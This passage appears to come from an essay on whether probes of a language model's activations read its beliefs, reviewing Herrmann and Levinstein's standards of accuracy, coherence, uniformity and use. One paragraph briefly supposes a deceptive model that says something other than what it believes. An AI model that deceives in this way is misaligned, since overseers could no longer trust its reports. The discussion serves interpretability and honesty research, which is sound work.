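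More varied data will rule out this interpretation, but Herrmann and Levinstein point out that there are many others. The representation could instead mean that a sentence is "true and easy to verify online", or "accepted by most Westerners". On the settled, factual questions that we can use for testing, these properties nearly always coincide with truth. We had the same problem when we tested the horse detector only in good light, where "horse" tied with "horse or cow at night". If we add questions that the model gets wrong, training a probe for accuracy pushes it away from the model's beliefs and toward something that tracks the truth better. Herrmann and Levinstein hope instead to identify the representation on easy questions first, and then use it to find the model's false beliefs elsewhere.

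Their second standard, coherence, requires that the model's credences approximately obey the laws of probability and stay the same when a sentence is rephrased. We can test this without knowing which sentences are true. We may not know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the model's credences that it is even and that it is odd should add up to 1. However, what most Westerners believe may be nearly as coherent as the truth, and what is true in some other possible world is perfectly coherent.

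The third, uniformity, requires the same decoding method to work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers. Without it, we couldn't extend a probe from easy questions to ones whose answers we don't know. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction corresponding to truth could differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein add that a better understanding of networks might reveal a uniform method more complicated than a single direction.

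The last standard, use, is that the model should rely on the representation as an agent relies on its beliefs. Suppose we ask a model which of several objects to take on a rainy day, and it recommends an umbrella. We then alter its activations so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If it now recommends a newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief. Harding's earlier criteria for linguistic representations also include use, and separately require that misrepresentation be possible. Herrmann and Levinstein consider that requirement redundant, because a model that represents truth can always represent a false sentence as true.

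It is harder to test whether a model uses its beliefs than whether it uses a representation of an Othello board. We know what a network that predicts legal moves should do if a disc changes owner. But an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, and the same belief would lead them to say different things. We therefore can't predict the effect of changing a belief without knowing something about the model's aims, just as we couldn't predict whether Marta would take her umbrella without knowing what she wanted.

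Keeling and Street question whether a representation that tracks truth has to be a belief. If a model desired true propositions more strongly than false ones, a probe could predict truth from the strength of those desires. It would be just as accurate as a probe that read credences, even though it was reading desires.
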